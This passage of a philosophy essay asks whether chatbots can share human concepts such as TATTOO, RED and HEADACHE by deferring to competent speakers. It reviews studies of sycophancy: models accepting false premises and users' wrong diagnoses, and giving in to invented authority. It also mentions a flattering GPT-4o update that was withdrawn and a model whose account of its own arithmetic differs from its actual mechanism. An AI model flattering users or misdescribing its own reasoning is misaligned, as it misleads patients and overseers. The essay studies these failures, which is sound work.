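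Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, studied whether chatbots go along with users who are mistaken about what words refer to. They used 50 pairs of brand and generic names, each pair naming a single drug. In one example, a patient asks why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. She thinks the names refer to two different drugs, and anyone deferring to pharmacists would tell her that they don't. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini went along with all 50 requests, and Llama3-8B went along with 47. Llama3-70B refused more requests than the others, but still fewer than half.

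Ignorance doesn't explain this, because the same models could match brand names to generic names almost perfectly. When the prompt said that they could refuse and reminded them to recall the facts first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o turned down 47 of the 50 requests and gave the right reason. So they had the pharmacists' usage available, and the wording of the prompt determined whether they applied it. These models are now old, and the user in this study makes a false assumption rather than correcting the chatbot.

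*The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tests something closer to a correction and includes recent models. A simulated patient pushes back against a diagnosis for three turns and proposes a wrong one. The two best models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, adopted the patient's diagnosis in 10.7 and 15.7 per cent of conversations respectively at the first of the study's four levels of mistaken belief. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5 per cent of conversations at that level, so in about a quarter of them it switched to a diagnosis the patient hadn't suggested. That looks less like flattery than low confidence in its original diagnosis. Most changes came after the first objection.

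*Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It tested 20 model configurations under five levels of pressure about the contents of health records. In the authority condition, the user claims that a doctor named in the record has verified the false entry and orders the model to withdraw its disagreement. Even GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 occasionally gave in to some form of pressure. A chatbot that defers to doctors must be able to doubt a user who merely says that a doctor agrees with her.

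Some yielding is reasonable. If you aren't sure whether henna counts as a tattoo and someone tells you that it does, you will probably believe her. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) therefore measures conformity against how uncertain the model was to begin with. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) found that, with reasoning switched on, Qwen adopted the user's wrong answer in 56.1 per cent of the cases where it had started out uncertain, and Doubao did so in 39.8 per cent. Reasoning seems to have hurt the models in these cases, though it also made both less likely to retreat from a correct answer into uncertainty.

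An experiment that counts only surrendered right answers can't tell us whether a model defers, because a model that never listened to anyone would get a perfect score. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses two measures:

regressive sycophancy = share of exchanges in which a rebuttal turns a right answer into a wrong one

progressive sycophancy = share of exchanges in which a rebuttal turns a wrong answer into a right one

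"Progressive sycophancy" is an odd name for accepting a good correction. It makes more sense in the study that uses it, because even the correct rebuttals there rest on invented citations, so a model that accepts one reaches the correct answer for a bad reason.

*Room to Reconsider* (2026) also counts both kinds of change, and finds that the balance between them depends on how much the model can write before it answers. A model with room to reason can respond to a bare challenge by checking its work. The same model may therefore seem to flatter the user when it has to answer in one word, but to listen carefully when it can write a paragraph. This makes it harder for a philosopher to say what the model is disposed to do, but not impossible, since people also give worse answers when hurried.

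### Following the word or following the speaker

A chatbot that defers to its users matches its use of "tattoo" to how competent speakers use the word, while a sycophantic one matches whoever is speaking. The pen mark example is consistent with both, so telling them apart requires cases where the user is wrong or where a better source disagrees with the user.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tested models with prompts that contained the user's stated belief and a contrary claim from an apparently reliable source. The models sided with the source more often than with the user. They also kept taking up information from the prompt when they were no longer acting as an assistant with a user to please. This is some of the best evidence that chatbots can weigh one speaker against another, as deference requires, although it concerns factual claims rather than the meanings of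 words.

The same study then found and removed a tiny set of weights that supports sycophancy in open models. Sycophancy fell sharply and the models kept most of their other abilities, but they became worse at accepting corrections from reliable sources. *Room to Reconsider* mentions another method of suppressing sycophancy that also suppressed agreement with users who were right.

This is compatible with chatbots having a capacity for deference, although a critic of Butlin could take it to show only a general tendency to give in that sometimes does good. If a person lost the ability to believe what others told her, she would escape many lies but also stop learning from her doctor, and we wouldn't conclude that she had never really trusted her doctor. A single mechanism for taking things on trust can serve deference as long as something else adjusts it to the source. In present models something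 does adjust it, but not reliably.

Another way to study the influence of speakers is to take the user out of the argument. Rabbani, Sahoo and colleagues (2026), in *DialDefer*, presented the same claim either as a bare statement or as the words of a speaker in a dialogue, and asked the model whether the statement, or the speaker, was correct. In one example, a friend's private details have been published online, and the advice is to block the culprit and ignore him. GPT-4o-mini rejected this as a statement and endorsed it when "Speaker 2" had said it. Rabbani and colleagues call such shifts "dialogic deference", which isn't deference in Butlin's sense, since nobody corrects the model and no word's meaning is in question. Their score is

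DDS = (accuracy on correct speakers − accuracy on true statements) − (accuracy on incorrect speakers − accuracy on false statements)

A positive score means that the model agrees more readily when a claim is attributed to a speaker. The study covered 3,244 items and four models. Qwen-2.5-7B was 15.8 points more accurate on correct speakers than on true statements and 18.0 points less accurate on incorrect speakers than on false statements, which gives a score of 33.8. Its average accuracy fell only from 60.4 to 59.2 per cent, so a test of average accuracy alone would have missed the effect. GPT-4o scored close to zero overall only because its positive and negative scores offset each other. It scored −53 on graduate-level science, where it agreed less readily with speakers than with statements, and +58 on personal disputes from Reddit.

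The speakers' names made little difference to GPT-4o-mini, but labelling the second speaker "User" rather than "LLM" made a difference of 17.7 points. Rabbani and colleagues suggest that models treat disagreeing with a human as worse than disagreeing with a machine. This is plainly a bias on the general-knowledge questions in that experiment, but it might not be one on questions about words. If human speakers settle what "tattoo" means, a chatbot ought to give more weight to a person's use of the word than to another chatbot's. The experiment can't show whether the models distinguish between facts and words in this way, but someone could easily rerun it with questions about what words apply to.

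### What outlasts the conversation

All these results concern how a model responds to the text it is given. ChatGPT and several of its rivals can now also save notes about a user, or search her earlier conversations, and add what they find to that text. A stored correction then works much as if the user had repeated it at the start of the next conversation, so the model will probably follow it about as reliably as a correction made within a conversation.

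How useful a saved note is depends on what it says. After Butlin's exchange, a chatbot might save "The mark on her arm is biro", "She doesn't call pen marks tattoos" or "Pen marks aren't tattoos." The first is about an arm, the second is about a user, and the third is about what the word "tattoo" applies to. Only the third would help the chatbot with a different mark and a different speaker. But memories of this kind normally belong to one person's account, so even that note wouldn't help another patient with felt-tip on her leg.

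Changes to the weights do reach other users, but a correction can be lost before it affects the weights. Companies train on a selection of the conversations and ratings they collect, and a thumbs-down on a reply about tattoos doesn't record that the user objected to the word "tattoo". Ratings also reward agreeable replies. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users. It later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably helped weaken the signal that kept sycophancy in check. It added that memory could sometimes make sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Training on users' feedback can therefore make a chatbot more compliant without teaching it anything about how people use words.

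Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training creates sycophancy or only brings it out. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* treats sycophancy as a result of aligning a model too strongly with its users' views. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* reviews a 2026 study that concludes models "barely cave" before such training, and another that finds an internal direction for sycophancy very early in the training of OLMo-3, long before anyone rated its answers. The paper also warns that a finished chatbot may change its answers less than the model it came from while giving the user's claim just as much weight internally.

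Training can change how a model responds to mistaken users. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini further on 300 illogical requests about drugs, each paired with a clear refusal. On cancer drugs that weren't in the training set, its refusals rose from 12 in 100 to all 100, and 79 of those gave the right reason. The effect carried over to requests about singers, writers and places with two names. The retrained GPT-4o-mini complied with only 15 out of 20 reasonable requests, and a retrained Llama3-8B with 12, though Chen and colleagues say that the models didn't become too wary. The models had learnt a general policy about whom to believe. This part of deference has to be in the weights, and training on 300 examples changed it considerably.

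### People who accept bad corrections

A defender of Butlin can reply that people accept bad corrections too, and nobody denies that they have concepts. Vikram Jaswal and Ellen Markman reported in 2007 that two-year-olds who saw a cat-like animal expected it to drink milk, but if an adult called it a dog, they tended to expect it to chew a bone. These children trusted the adult too much, but they still met Butlin's criterion, because they changed what they expected of the animal along with its name.

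Children soon become choosier about whom they learn words from. In an experiment that Melissa Koenig and Paul Harris published in 2005, one adult named familiar objects correctly and another named them incorrectly, and then the two gave different names for a new object. Four-year-olds preferred the name from the adult who had been right. Three-year-olds didn't in that experiment, though they did prefer an adult who knew the names of things to one who said she didn't.

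Adults don't reliably defer to experts either. Nick Braisby asked people in 2001 whether living things still belonged to the same kind after genetic changes. They deferred to experts only under some conditions, and they also deferred to non-experts.

So it would be unfair to require that a chatbot never accept a wrong correction, but the comparison with children doesn't excuse everything. A four-year-old who has been misled into believing that a cat is a dog can recover because she keeps track of who tends to be right. She will hear other people say "cat", remember it, and learn to be more careful about the adult who misled her. A chatbot could do something similar within one long conversation, but it usually has no record of a new user and has to judge that user's competence from what they write.

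### A test with tattoos

In a hypothetical test, experimenters give a medical chatbot four corrections, each in a separate conversation. Two come from patients and two from doctors, and one correction in each pair is wrong.

| Speaker | Correction | Right? | What a deferring chatbot should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | "Pen marks aren't tattoos." | Yes | Stop counting pen marks |
| Doctor | "The dots they inked into her skin for radiotherapy are tattoos." | Yes | Start counting them |
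| Patient | "It isn't a tattoo unless a machine made it." | No | Go on counting handmade ones |
| Doctor | "Only black ink counts." | No | Go on counting coloured ones |

Experimenters should give a correct correction only when the chatbot has misused the word, and a mistaken one only when it has used the word correctly. Many chatbots already say that pen marks aren't tattoos, so the experimenters may have to find another mark or word that a particular chatbot gets wrong. They should also first explain how each mark was made, so that any disagreement is only about the word. They would repeat each conversation many times, varying the wording and how much the chatbot can reason.

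The experimenters then score the chatbot on new cases, such as whether it still counts a highlighter drawing on a child's leg as a tattoo after the correction about pen marks. Next, they test how it handles diagnosis. A patient describes a rash around a mark without using the word "tattoo", and the experimenters check whether the chatbot asks about needles and infection when it should, and about the ink in the pen when that is more relevant. Finally, they ask again after thirty messages about hay fever, and again in a new conversation, with the memory switched on and then off.

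Suppose one chatbot applies 95 per cent of right corrections to new cases, and 90 per cent of wrong ones. It learns readily, but it follows whoever is speaking. A second applies 80 per cent of the right corrections and 15 per cent of the wrong ones, roughly as one would expect of a fallible speaker who is disposed to defer. A third applies only 10 per cent of the right ones and 5 per cent of the wrong ones, so it is resisting correction in general. A chatbot that accepted wrong corrections only from doctors would be deferring to credentials, which is better than deferring to everybody but still isn't tracking the word's meaning.

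The score on diagnosis matters as much as the score on new cases, because it can reveal that a chatbot has changed only its wording. Results after a delay need more careful interpretation, because a chatbot that loses the correction in a new conversation with no memory may still have the disposition, like the woman with amnesia. But if the correction disappears after thirty messages in the same conversation, and nothing suggests that the user has changed her mind, that is evidence against the disposition.

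A chatbot might still reject the remark about black ink only because training has permanently fixed its use of "tattoo", in which case it would be right without deferring to anyone. The experimenters can check this with a newly invented word. Several nurses at an imaginary clinic could use "sprill" for the red line that a tight sock leaves, while a visitor uses it for any red line. A chatbot that defers would follow the nurses' usage rather than the visitor's. If the nurses then began to use the word for marks left by watch straps as well, the chatbot would do the same, and its advice about sprills would change too. A chatbot that adopted the visitor's usage because she wrote last, or that kept applying the word only to sock marks after the nurses had extended it, would lack the disposition that Butlin's argument needs.

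## Whether thin understanding or missing experience blocks the concept

A critic might say that a chatbot could pass every part of that test and still lack the concept TATTOO, because it has never had skin or seen ink. Butlin admits that the chatbot's ignorance would be unusual. Burge's patient has had years of aching joints but lacks a fact found in any medical dictionary, whereas a medical chatbot would know what the dictionary says about headaches, and much more, but would never have been in pain. Butlin counts this lack of experience as another form of incomplete understanding, which externalists already accept as compatible with having a concept. The critic can reply that externalists made allowances for people like the patient, and that extending them to the chatbot requires a further argument.

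### How little is too little

Externalists, including Burge, agree that having a concept requires some minimum understanding of it. Brown (2000) gives a reason for this minimum in *Critical Reasoning, Understanding and Self-Knowledge*. Burge had argued that people can examine and revise their own thoughts only if they generally know what they are thinking. Brown adds that they must also understand a fair amount about the concepts in those thoughts. For example, a woman who suspects she has caught a virus can question her suspicion only if she has some idea of what would count against it.

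Brown's limit applies to the whole set of concepts that someone thinks with, and the reason for it concerns the ability to evaluate thoughts. Missing experience doesn't obviously take that ability away, though it seems to put a chatbot in a worse position than any of Burge's characters. Burge's patient is confused about one word and understands the words around it, whereas a chatbot lacks experience of everything it discusses. But if a chatbot concludes that a mark wasn't a tattoo because it came off in the bath, it has the kind of understanding that Brown's argument requires, even though it has no experience of baths. A chatbot that could recite a definition of "tattoo" but draw no conclusions from it would be much closer to the limit.

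Butlin notes that Goldberg also thinks people can fail to share a concept when one of them understands too little. In 1992, the philosopher Christopher Peacocke drew a different line, between possessing a concept and meeting the conditions under which others can truly use it to report one's beliefs. He held that we can truly say someone believes a thing to be red if she sincerely says it is, knows roughly what kind of word "red" is, and defers to other speakers about the word. On his account, possessing the concept RED requires much more, and nobody possesses a concept she incompletely understands.

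If Peacocke is right, Butlin's chatbot doesn't possess TATTOO, but then Burge's patient doesn't possess ARTHRITIS either. We can still truly report that the patient has beliefs about arthritis. Butlin could accept the same status for the chatbot, if it can speak sincerely, because he is mainly concerned with what its thoughts refer to.

### Right definitions, wrong examples

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, found models that came fairly close to reciting definitions they couldn't use. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, including slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models' definitions were right 94.2 per cent of the time. But models that had defined a concept correctly failed on 40 per cent of the tasks that asked them to produce an example of it. They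 also failed on 40 per cent of the tasks that asked them to edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. When they only had to say whether an example fitted, they were wrong a little over a quarter of the time, and guessing would have made them wrong half the time. (Mancoridis and colleagues report this last figure as 0.55, because they double it so that 1 means guessing.)

In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when it then completed a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". When the researchers asked whether the two words rhyme, it said they don't.

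The name comes from the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly put up to impress Catherine the Great. The formal definition starts with an interpretation of a concept, which is a function *f* that assigns 1 to whatever a thinker accepts as a correct use of the concept and 0 to everything else. The correct interpretation is *f\**. A keystone *S* is a minimal set of questions that a human being can answer correctly only if she has the correct interpretation. A model has Potemkin understanding when

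*f*(*x*) = *f\**(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, but *f* ≠ *f\**

People tend to misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will say so if you ask her, and her own haikus will all be wrong in the same way. So asking her for the definition will usually expose her mistake. If a model's mistakes don't follow this pattern, we learn much less about it by asking the same question.

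Burge's patient has the opposite problem to GPT-4o. He has the wrong idea of what arthritis is but applies the word correctly to his wrists and fingers. Still, many students can recite a definition but fail to recognise an example, and Mancoridis and colleagues didn't measure how often people do this on their tasks. They only give examples of errors that, in their view, nobody who understood the concept would make. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better* (2026) argues that an earlier comparison of models and people overestimated the people, which is a reason to measure human performance here too. Some tasks were also hard. One set asked whether Reddit users were showing particular psychological biases, and behavioural scientists had to supply the answers.

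The "soft" example is harder to dismiss, because GPT-4o contradicted itself. Mancoridis and colleagues tested for this separately, by having a model produce an example or a non-example of a concept and later asking the same model which it was. GPT-4o disagreed with itself in about 32 per cent of cases. A person with a mistaken idea of slant rhyme would at least stand by her own examples. But DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, disagreed with itself in only about 2 per cent of cases, even though it misapplied concepts roughly as often as the other models. Its mistakes look more like ordinary misconceptions. (All of these models are now well out of date.)

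Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, use the term "Performance–Existence Fallacy" for treating poor performance as evidence that a system lacks a mental capacity. They point out that small children make up answers and wander off mid-conversation, and nobody concludes that they can't think. This is a good warning against hasty conclusions, but it goes too far if it means that failure is never evidence. If a parrot says "elm" but can do nothing else with the word, that is a reason to doubt that it has the concept. Millière and Buckner more carefully treat performance as defeasible evidence in both directions, since a system can fail for reasons unrelated to the ability in question or succeed by a shallow trick.

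In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) explain how a model could define a concept well but apply it badly. They argue that many mechanisms work in parallel inside a language model, so the ones that produce an explanation may not be the ones that do the task. For example, when Claude adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the answer is near 92 and another works out that it ends in 5. But if a user asks how it got 95, Claude describes the method children learn at school.

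They don't think GPT-4o's understanding of rhyme schemes was just a facade, since it could explain the scheme and recognise that the words didn't rhyme. We can't tell from its behaviour alone whether the mechanism it needed to write the poem was missing, or was present but overridden by others. In another study they cite, models got sequences of brackets wrong because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones. When researchers amplified the reliable ones, accuracy rose from about zero to nearly 100 per cent.

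These findings bear more on whether a chatbot has a single concept than on what the concept refers to. Suppose a chatbot defines a tattoo as ink under the skin, but the state it uses for the definition plays no part when it decides whether a felt-tip drawing is a tattoo. Then it is misleading to say that the chatbot has the concept TATTOO but understands it incompletely. Correcting it might not help, because it could agree that pen marks aren't tattoos, which its definition already implied, and still call the next pen mark a tattoo. But if the same state is used in both tasks and something else sometimes overrides it, the chatbot is more like a doctor who can list the signs of meningitis but misses them when tired.

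### Mary and the word "red"

Some philosophers hold that no amount of information can provide certain concepts. They usually define a phenomenal concept as one that a thinker can possess only if she has had a particular kind of conscious experience. If PAIN is a phenomenal concept, a chatbot that has never felt pain can't have it. It might then lack HEADACHE too, and perhaps even ARTHRITIS.

The best-known case for such concepts comes from a thought experiment that Frank Jackson published in 1982. Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learnt every scientific fact about colour. When she leaves the room and sees something red for the first time, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that some facts are not physical. Many philosophers who disagreed with him replied that Mary learns no new fact but acquires a new concept, a phenomenal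 one, for something she already knew about.

In 2009 Derek Ball used social externalism to argue that there are no phenomenal concepts. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The English word "red" expresses the concept RED.
2. If social externalism is true, a speaker can acquire the concept that a word expresses from other speakers, even if her understanding is incomplete.
3. Mary has read a great deal about red and uses the word as other English speakers do.
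4. So she can have RED before she leaves the room.
5. So RED is not a phenomenal concept.

The same reasoning applies to "pain", and it would apply to a chatbot as well as to Mary if a chatbot can acquire concepts from speakers this way.

A defender of phenomenal concepts can reject the first premise by saying that "red" expresses two concepts: RED-P, which requires experience of the colour, and RED-N, which doesn't. Speakers can pick up only RED-N from each other's words. Butlin thinks this has implausible consequences. Suppose that Mary, still in her room, thinks that seeing red is a phenomenal state, and a colleague who has seen red all her life expresses a thought in the same words. Mary's thought must contain RED-N, because she doesn't have RED-P. The defender would have to say that the two women are thinking different things, although they seem to agree; that the colleague has two concepts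 that she expresses with one word; or that the colleague also lacks RED-P, which would make it hard to see who has it.

The second option is less strange than Butlin suggests. Kripke described a man, Peter, who has heard of Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the politician and doesn't realise that they are the same person. Peter has one name but two ways of thinking about the person it refers to. Similarly, a sighted person could have two ways of thinking about red, although she would know that both were about the same colour.

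Defenders could also redefine a phenomenal concept as one that someone can have *without deferring* only if she has had the experience. Mary would then have RED by deferring while she was in the room, and would have it without deferring once she had seen something red. This seems a sensible way to describe what changes for her, and it is compatible with Butlin's claim, which is only that a chatbot can have our concepts by deferring.

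Butlin argues that even if there are two concepts, RED-N is enough to understand the word "red." Mary knows that the word picks out a colour with certain cultural associations and a wavelength of about 625 to 740 nanometres, so she can presumably understand the sentence "Rashes are typically red." If RED-N and RED-P refer to the same colour, they have the same content in Butlin's sense, and her thought about rashes is true in the same circumstances as her colleague's. The colleague knows something about red that Mary doesn't, but that is a difference in their conceptions of it.

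### Perception, bodies and the word "kick"

Empiricists about concepts make a broader claim. Jesse Prinz argued in 2002 that concepts are made of representations that come from perception, so someone who thinks about dogs draws on stored traces of how dogs look, sound and feel. A strict empiricist could conclude that a text-only chatbot lacks TATTOO as well as RED.

But what a concept is made of doesn't determine what it refers to. Prinz himself distinguishes a concept's reference from its "cognitive content", and allows that the two can vary separately. Putnam's perceptual traces of elms are the same as his traces of beeches, yet his two concepts refer to different trees. To show that a chatbot's concept can't refer to tattoos, an empiricist would also have to claim that a system can't refer to a thing without first perceiving it or something like it.

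Theorists of embodied cognition argue that having a concept also requires a body. In 2005 Friedemann Pulvermüller described evidence that reading the word "kick" activates areas of the motor cortex associated with the legs. One might infer that a link to the mechanism for kicking is essential to the concept KICK. Butlin replies that Zion Clark, an athlete born without legs, can certainly understand the sentence "Smith kicked the winning penalty." The brain activity might also be an effect of understanding the word, just as your mouth may water when you read about lemons.

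Butlin makes the same point about colour with Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at nineteen months, learnt to read Braille and to write, took a degree and became an author. It would be very odd to say that she didn't understand the word "red". Keller isn't a perfect example, because she could see and hear before then. Butlin also acknowledges that Keller's conception of red and Clark's conception of kicking are probably closer to other people's than a chatbot's would be. Keller could feel the warmth of a fire and Clark can watch a football match, whereas a text-only chatbot has no experience to draw on.

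### What blind people know about colour

People who have been blind from birth are a better test than Keller. In 2019 Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny compared what 20 such people and two groups of sighted people knew about the appearance of animals. The blind and sighted participants largely agreed about size, shape and texture, but not about colour. This was surprising because sighted people find colour the easiest feature to describe, so blind people might be expected to have heard most about it. The blind participants seemed to infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived, instead of remembering descriptions.

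In a 2021 follow-up by Kim, Bedny and colleagues, blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups thought that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to match in colour than two cars. They also made similar predictions about invented objects and explained them in similar ways.

Strictly speaking, these experiments measure conceptions, but it is hard to describe the results without crediting the blind participants with colour concepts, because someone who isn't sure whether bananas are yellow is still wondering about yellow. The 2021 results also count against the idea that a person who has never seen colours can only repeat what others say about them. They don't show whether a system with no senses could do as well. Any current chatbot will say that bananas are yellow, but Kim and Bedny's work suggests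 that knowing such facts is the less important part of understanding colour.

### Ratings of flowers and justice

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models with people in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models rate about 4,400 words that people had already rated in large surveys. Some questions covered qualities such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is. Others covered how much people experience it through each of the senses, or through actions with parts of the body such as the hands or torso.

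Xu and colleagues then checked whether a model's ratings agreed with a person's as closely as another person's did. They found no sign that the model did worse in 16 of 28 comparisons on qualities such as pleasantness and excitement. The same was true in only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for actions, and all six involved GPT-4. To explain the result for actions, they suggest that people write less about movement than about other things, or that understanding movement depends more on having a body. For the second explanation, they cite evidence that damage to the motor cortex impairs the processing of action words.

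Xu and colleagues' comparison measures how far the models' conceptions differ from ours. It does not show that the models lacked the concept FLOWER. When the researchers first asked the models how much they experienced things by sensing or moving, the models replied that they had no bodies, so the researchers asked how much *human beings* experience things in these ways. A model that answers poorly has false beliefs about how people experience flowers, and it could hardly have those beliefs without thinking about flowers.

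All four of those models date from 2023, but differences remain in newer ones. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, mainly on abstract words such as "justice". They asked the models to list whatever came to mind for each word, then sorted the answers into types. The models gave more verbal associations than people did, and fewer answers about emotions and inner states. The best model's correlation with human answers was only 0.37, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. When the models instead rated words on dimensions the researchers named, the best reached 0.76, compared with about 0.89 for people.

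So the models had much of the relevant information but didn't use it unless someone asked. This resembles the gap between defining a concept and applying it, except that there is no correct list of things that justice brings to mind. A lawyer and a prisoner would list different things, even though both were thinking about justice.

### From tattoos to headaches

Lack of experience matters more for some concepts than others. It also matters less than it did when Butlin wrote, because many chatbots now accept photographs.

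| Concept | What makes it apply | What a photograph adds |
|---|---|---|
| TATTOO | How someone made the mark | The look of the mark, but seldom how it got there |
| RASH | The condition of the skin | Its colour, texture and extent |
| RED | The colour of a surface | Differences in colour that the chatbot can detect for itself |
| HEADACHE | How a person's head feels | At most a sign, such as a hand pressed to the forehead |

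TATTOO is the easiest of the four concepts for a chatbot to have, because no particular sensation is essential to it. Even a blind person can have it. A photograph mainly makes correction easier. If a patient sends a picture and says that the mark isn't a tattoo, both she and the chatbot can see the mark, which is part of what Davidson wanted when he proposed putting the machine in view. But a good transfer can look just like a tattoo, so the chatbot would still have to ask how the mark was made.

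RASH depends more on appearance, so photographs help more with it. A chatbot that has read that rashes are typically red may not expect them to look brown or purple on dark skin, as they often do, and photographs could correct that. Many rashes itch, but not all do, so someone who had never itched could still know perfectly well what a rash was.

A text-only chatbot has to take other people's word for what falls under the concept RED, whereas one that processes images can pick out the red patch in a photograph without being told, and could even notice that a user has described it wrongly. Some evidence suggests that training on images makes models' treatment of such concepts more like people's. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4, which learnt from images, improved on the text-only GPT-3.5 mostly on features that people associate with vision. That association accounted for about 70 per cent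 of the variation in the improvement, compared with about 26 per cent for the two Google models. The models also differed in other ways, so images may not explain all of the improvement.

None of this would satisfy someone who believes in RED-P, unless processing an image involves an experience of colour. If Mary had a wavelength meter in her room, she could sort ripe tomatoes from green ones, but she still wouldn't know what red looks like.

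HEADACHE is the hardest case, and images hardly help a chatbot with it. A photograph of a man clutching his head is only further evidence that he is in pain, and a scan may show a tumour but not the ache. On the covariation account, a chatbot's symbol can refer to headaches because of what patients tell it, and externalism gives no special reason to treat "headache" differently from "tattoo". But if any concepts are phenomenal, concepts of pain are among the most likely to be, and a chatbot without feelings would have only non-phenomenal concepts of pain.

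Some human cases come close to the chatbot's. Some adults have never had a headache, though they have had other pains, and a very few people are born unable to feel pain. In 2006 Nicolas Danziger and colleagues reported that such patients rated verbal descriptions of painful situations much as other people did, and judged pain from people's faces about as well. But they gave lower and more varied ratings to video clips that showed painful events without the victim's reaction. It would be strange to say that these patients weren't thinking about pain when they underestimated it. Their different conception of pain led them to make mistakes that someone could correct.

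A chatbot may lack sensations of every kind, which would make it less like us than those patients are. The lack would matter most when a patient tries to describe a feeling. Suppose she says, "It isn't really a headache, it's more of a pressure." A doctor can compare this with headaches and pressures she has felt herself. The chatbot can ask whether the feeling gets worse when the patient bends down, and it may have learned from thousands of other descriptions what that would suggest. But it can rely only on what people have told it about the difference between an ache and a pressure.
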